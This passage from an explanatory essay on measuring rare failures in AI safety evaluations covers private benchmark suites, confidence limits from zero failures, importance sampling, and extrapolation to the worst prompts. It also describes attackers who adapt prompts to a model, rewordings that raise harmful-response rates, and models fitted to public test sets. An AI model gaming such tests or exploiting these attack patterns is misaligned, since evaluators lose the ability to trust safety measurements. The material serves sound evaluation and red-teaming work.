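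Keeping prompts secret helps, but it is hard to do. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that every test of a commercial model sends the full prompt to the provider, which may log it. They recommend keeping the prompts private and publishing the design, so that outsiders can judge what the test measures. The industry group MLCommons divided a collection of safety prompts into a public practice test and a hidden official one. A model that does much better on the practice test has probably been fitted to it. Google went further in a pilot described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Outside evaluators tested a Gemini model in a sealed computing environment that hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

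A developer with millions of logged prompts can more simply draw a new random suite for each candidate model. Each candidate's margin of error is then valid even if engineers studied every earlier result. To keep comparisons fair, the developer can also run the previous model on the new suite, though this requires more grading. Redrawing doesn't work with herding, which selects the same prompts whenever it runs on the same pool with the same settings, so anyone who has both can also reconstruct the suite. A developer that trains on logged conversations must set some aside before training, because otherwise the whole pool leaks into the training data.

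### What zero failures can show

Suppose that a developer has avoided all these problems and finds no failures in m random prompts. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about

3/m

If a suite of 1,000 prompts produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A service that answers a million prompts a day could therefore produce 3,000 failures a day even though the suite found none.

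Estimating a failure rate takes more prompts than ruling out a high one. If a suite is expected to contain K failures, the actual number has a standard deviation of about √K. For a 95% margin of error equal to half the rate, 1.96/√K must equal 0.5, which gives a K of about 15. The table applies this to the invented pool's failure rate and to the actual and forecast rates of calculator hacking that Williams and colleagues reported.

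| Failures per 100,000 responses | Chance of none in 1,000 prompts | Prompts for a 95% chance of at least one | Prompts to estimate the rate to within half its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 | 0.9% | 640 | 3,300 |
| 35.2 | 70% | 8,500 | 44,000 |
| 1.7 | 98% | 176,000 | 900,000 |

Reliably detecting an improvement takes even more prompts. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate requires about 3,700 prompts per model. The number of prompts is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would require about 105,000 per model.

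All these figures assume independent prompts. Many suites contain families of prompts built from the same template, and a model tends to pass or fail a whole family together. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (s − 1)ρ, where s is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a suite of 1,000 prompts gives about as much information as 290 independent ones. Kaur notes that the correction is approximate when applied to counts of failures, but the true limit is certainly higher than 3/1,000.

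The limits also don't apply to suites chosen by herding or facility location, which involve no random draw.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The *evidential ceiling* is the largest factor by which one test result can shift the odds between two hypotheses under a given testing budget. Here the hypotheses are that the failure rate is an elevated p, or an acceptable rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. Finding no failures in n prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

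[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ exp(−np(1 − r))

The rarer the failure, the closer this factor is to 1 and the less a clean result changes the odds. With r = 0.5, a clean result on 1,000 prompts would cut the odds to less than a tenth of their previous value at the invented pool's rate of 0.47%, but only to 84% at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000.

Now suppose that a clean result must multiply the odds by τ or less to count as evidence, and that the developer can afford at most M prompts. Solving for p gives the boundary

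p_min ≈ −ln τ / (M(1 − r))

Kaur proves that a clean result on M or fewer prompts can be enough evidence above this rate but not below it, however diverse the prompts are. If halving the odds counts as enough evidence, r is one half, and M is 100,000, then the boundary is about 1.4 failures per 100,000 responses. If M is 1,000, it is about 139 per 100,000.

The theorem assumes approximately independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. The boundary also depends on what counts as enough evidence. Kaur derives τ from how bad each possible mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the odds to fall a hundredfold. For 100,000 prompts, this raises the boundary to about 9 per 100,000. The acceptable rate, r, matters less. Even if r were zero, the boundary for halving the odds would only fall to about 0.7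 per 100,000.

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and closely related to the 3/m limit. It is useful because it lets a developer work out beforehand whether a clean result would mean anything. For example, with 520 prompts and r = 0.5, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure whenever the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. At a rate of 1%, it provides 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits.

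### People who search for failures

So far the prompts have come from a distribution that pays no attention to the model. But some users look deliberately for prompts that make it fail. If they send a share e of the traffic, the overall failure rate is

(1 − e)u + ea

where u is the failure rate in ordinary use and a is the rate on attackers' prompts. A suite that perfectly represents ordinary use measures u, so it misstates the overall rate by e(a − u). Since both rates lie between 0 and 1, the error is never larger than e.

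An error in the estimated failure rate can be small in percentage points but large relative to the rate itself. If attackers send 0.1% of prompts and succeed with 20% of them, while ordinary prompts fail 0.01% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.03%. That is three times the ordinary rate, and attackers account for two thirds of all failures. The ordinary rate would be the same however often attackers succeeded.

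The failure rate also doesn't measure severity. In the same example, if an attacker's success did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary failure, attackers would cause more than 99.9% of the harm. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

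Including attackers' prompts in the pool doesn't solve the problem. A random suite of 1,000 prompts would contain about one of them on average, and 37% of such suites would contain none. Logged attacks were also aimed at an earlier model. After a release, attackers try new prompts, drop those that fail and share those that work, so both e and a can change within days. Unlike the counterexample at the start of this section, where the model adapts to the suite, this case involves prompts that adapt to the model, and drawing randomly from old logs doesn't protect against that.

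Even a correct value of a can understate what a determined attacker can do, because it counts attempts rather than people. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1%, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably do better.

### Over-sampling and importance sampling

The ceiling for a clean result depends on the failure rate among the tested prompts, which the developer can raise by choosing prompts more likely to cause failures. In the previous section's example, a classifier flagged 1% of messages, and these contained 90% of the failures. Failures are 90 times as common among flagged messages as overall, so detecting them takes far fewer tests. Weighting the results then restores the original proportions, as in Neyman's allocation.

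This approach assumes that the developer knows what share of traffic is flagged and that the classifier catches most failures. If the classifier misses many of them, over-sampling flagged messages leaves too few prompts to measure the failures among unflagged ones precisely. When half of a 1,000-prompt suite comes from the flagged 1% of messages, only 500 prompts are left for the other 99%. If none of those 500 prompts produces a failure, the upper limit on that group's failure rate is 0.6%, twice the limit that 1,000 random prompts would give.

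Importance sampling applies the same principle to a model's responses. For a given prompt, the developer samples responses from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. If p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of response y under the real model and the copy, and h(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k responses is

(1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

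For example, if the copy fails in 100 of 1,000 responses and each failure is 1,000 times less likely under the real model, the estimated failure probability is 1 in 10,000. Sampling the real model 1,000 times would usually produce no failures.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this on five small open models with 313 harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The experiments also showed why one response per prompt can mislead. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 responses to each request were sampled at random, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

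The same experiments provide strong evidence against smoothness. Angell and colleagues had another model produce 25 rewordings of each request, which were not designed to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, but ordinary sampling broadly confirmed the high estimates. If those two wordings had a similarity of 0.99, the failure function's norm would be at least 1.3, and the kernel-halving guarantee for 1,024 prompts would have a margin of about 1.7 percentage points.

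For the estimate to be unbiased, the copy must be able to produce every failure that the real model can, and in practice it must produce each kind often enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the copy rarely produces some kind of failure that matters under the real model, the weights for it become very large and the estimate can collapse. Suppose that half of a prompt's failure probability comes from a kind of response that the copy produces once in a million tries. A thousand samples will almost certainly miss it, so the estimate will be about half the true value, with nothing in the sample to show the error.

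In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model rather than from an altered copy. They use signals from inside the model to identify unfinished responses that seem likely to end in failure, and repeatedly shift effort towards them. If the signals predict failure poorly, the method loses much of its advantage.

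Neither method reduces the error from testing only some of the prompts. Suppose the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If every prompt fails with that probability, measuring a single prompt exactly gives the overall rate. But if one prompt in 100,000 always fails and the rest never do, a suite of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no failing prompt, however precisely the developer measures each one. Real failures are probably between these extremes.

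### Extrapolation from the worst prompts

A developer can also use the failure probabilities of tested prompts to predict how bad the worst untested ones will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this in three steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of every prompt in a random suite, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
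3. Extend the line to a larger n to predict the highest failure probability among n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. For many distributions, the upper tail eventually follows this pattern.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails once in 10,000 responses, and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 1,000 responses. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here 0.75. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then fail about 0.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. The developer can make this prediction without having seen any failures in ordinary use.

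Jones and colleagues used suites of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prompts sought dangerous chemical or biological information from older Claude models. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one specified harmful answer instead of any harmful answer. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 240 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been very far off. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and underestimates create false confidence.

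Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given failure probability were better, off by a factor of about six on average. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling to measure harmful answers more generally, forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5.

The method assumes that the suite and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the ten worst prompts show the shape of the tail. A separate cause of failure can break the second assumption. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger that makes the model fail every time, a suite of 1,000 will miss it in about 90% of draws, and there is no reason to expect the line fitted to the other prompts to predict these failures. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adjust their prompts to the model. Choosing the suite for diversity or difficulty would break the first assumption, so a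 random draw is better than a coreset here too.

Angell and colleagues obtained accurate forecasts of the same general kind on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst of the other 70%. But this was an easier test, because all the rewordings came from the same 309 requests, so almost every request in the 70% had close variants in the 30%.

### Why adversarial suites should stay separate

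None of these methods estimates how often future attackers will succeed, so developers also test models with prompts designed to make them fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging and representative prompts. OpenAI warns that error rates on the challenging ones do not represent average traffic.

Averaging results from representative and adversarial prompts can hide important changes. For example, suppose a suite has 900 representative prompts and 100 adversarial ones, and the old model fails on 0.2% of the representative prompts and 30% of the adversarial ones. The combined failure rate is 3.18%. If a new model fails on 0.6% and 25% respectively, the combined rate falls to 3.04%, although failures in ordinary use have tripled. The combined rate depends on how many prompts of each kind the developer included, and it doesn't correspond to any actual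 population of users.

Weights could correct for adversarial prompts only if the developer knew the attackers' share of traffic, e, and had a random sample of their future prompts. Otherwise, the developer can report the failure rate on ordinary traffic, u, separately and give a range for the overall failure rate, from (1 − e)u to (1 − e)u + e, using the largest plausible value of e.

According to Kaur, how strongly a failed adversarial attack suggests that a model is safe depends on how much more often the same procedure succeeds against an unsafe model than against a safe one. If it succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the tested model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. If the rates are 90% and 85%, it cuts them only to two thirds. The developer therefore has to try the procedure on a model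 known to be safe as well as on unsafe ones. The developer also has to count a whole campaign as one trial, since each attempt within it depends on the ones before.
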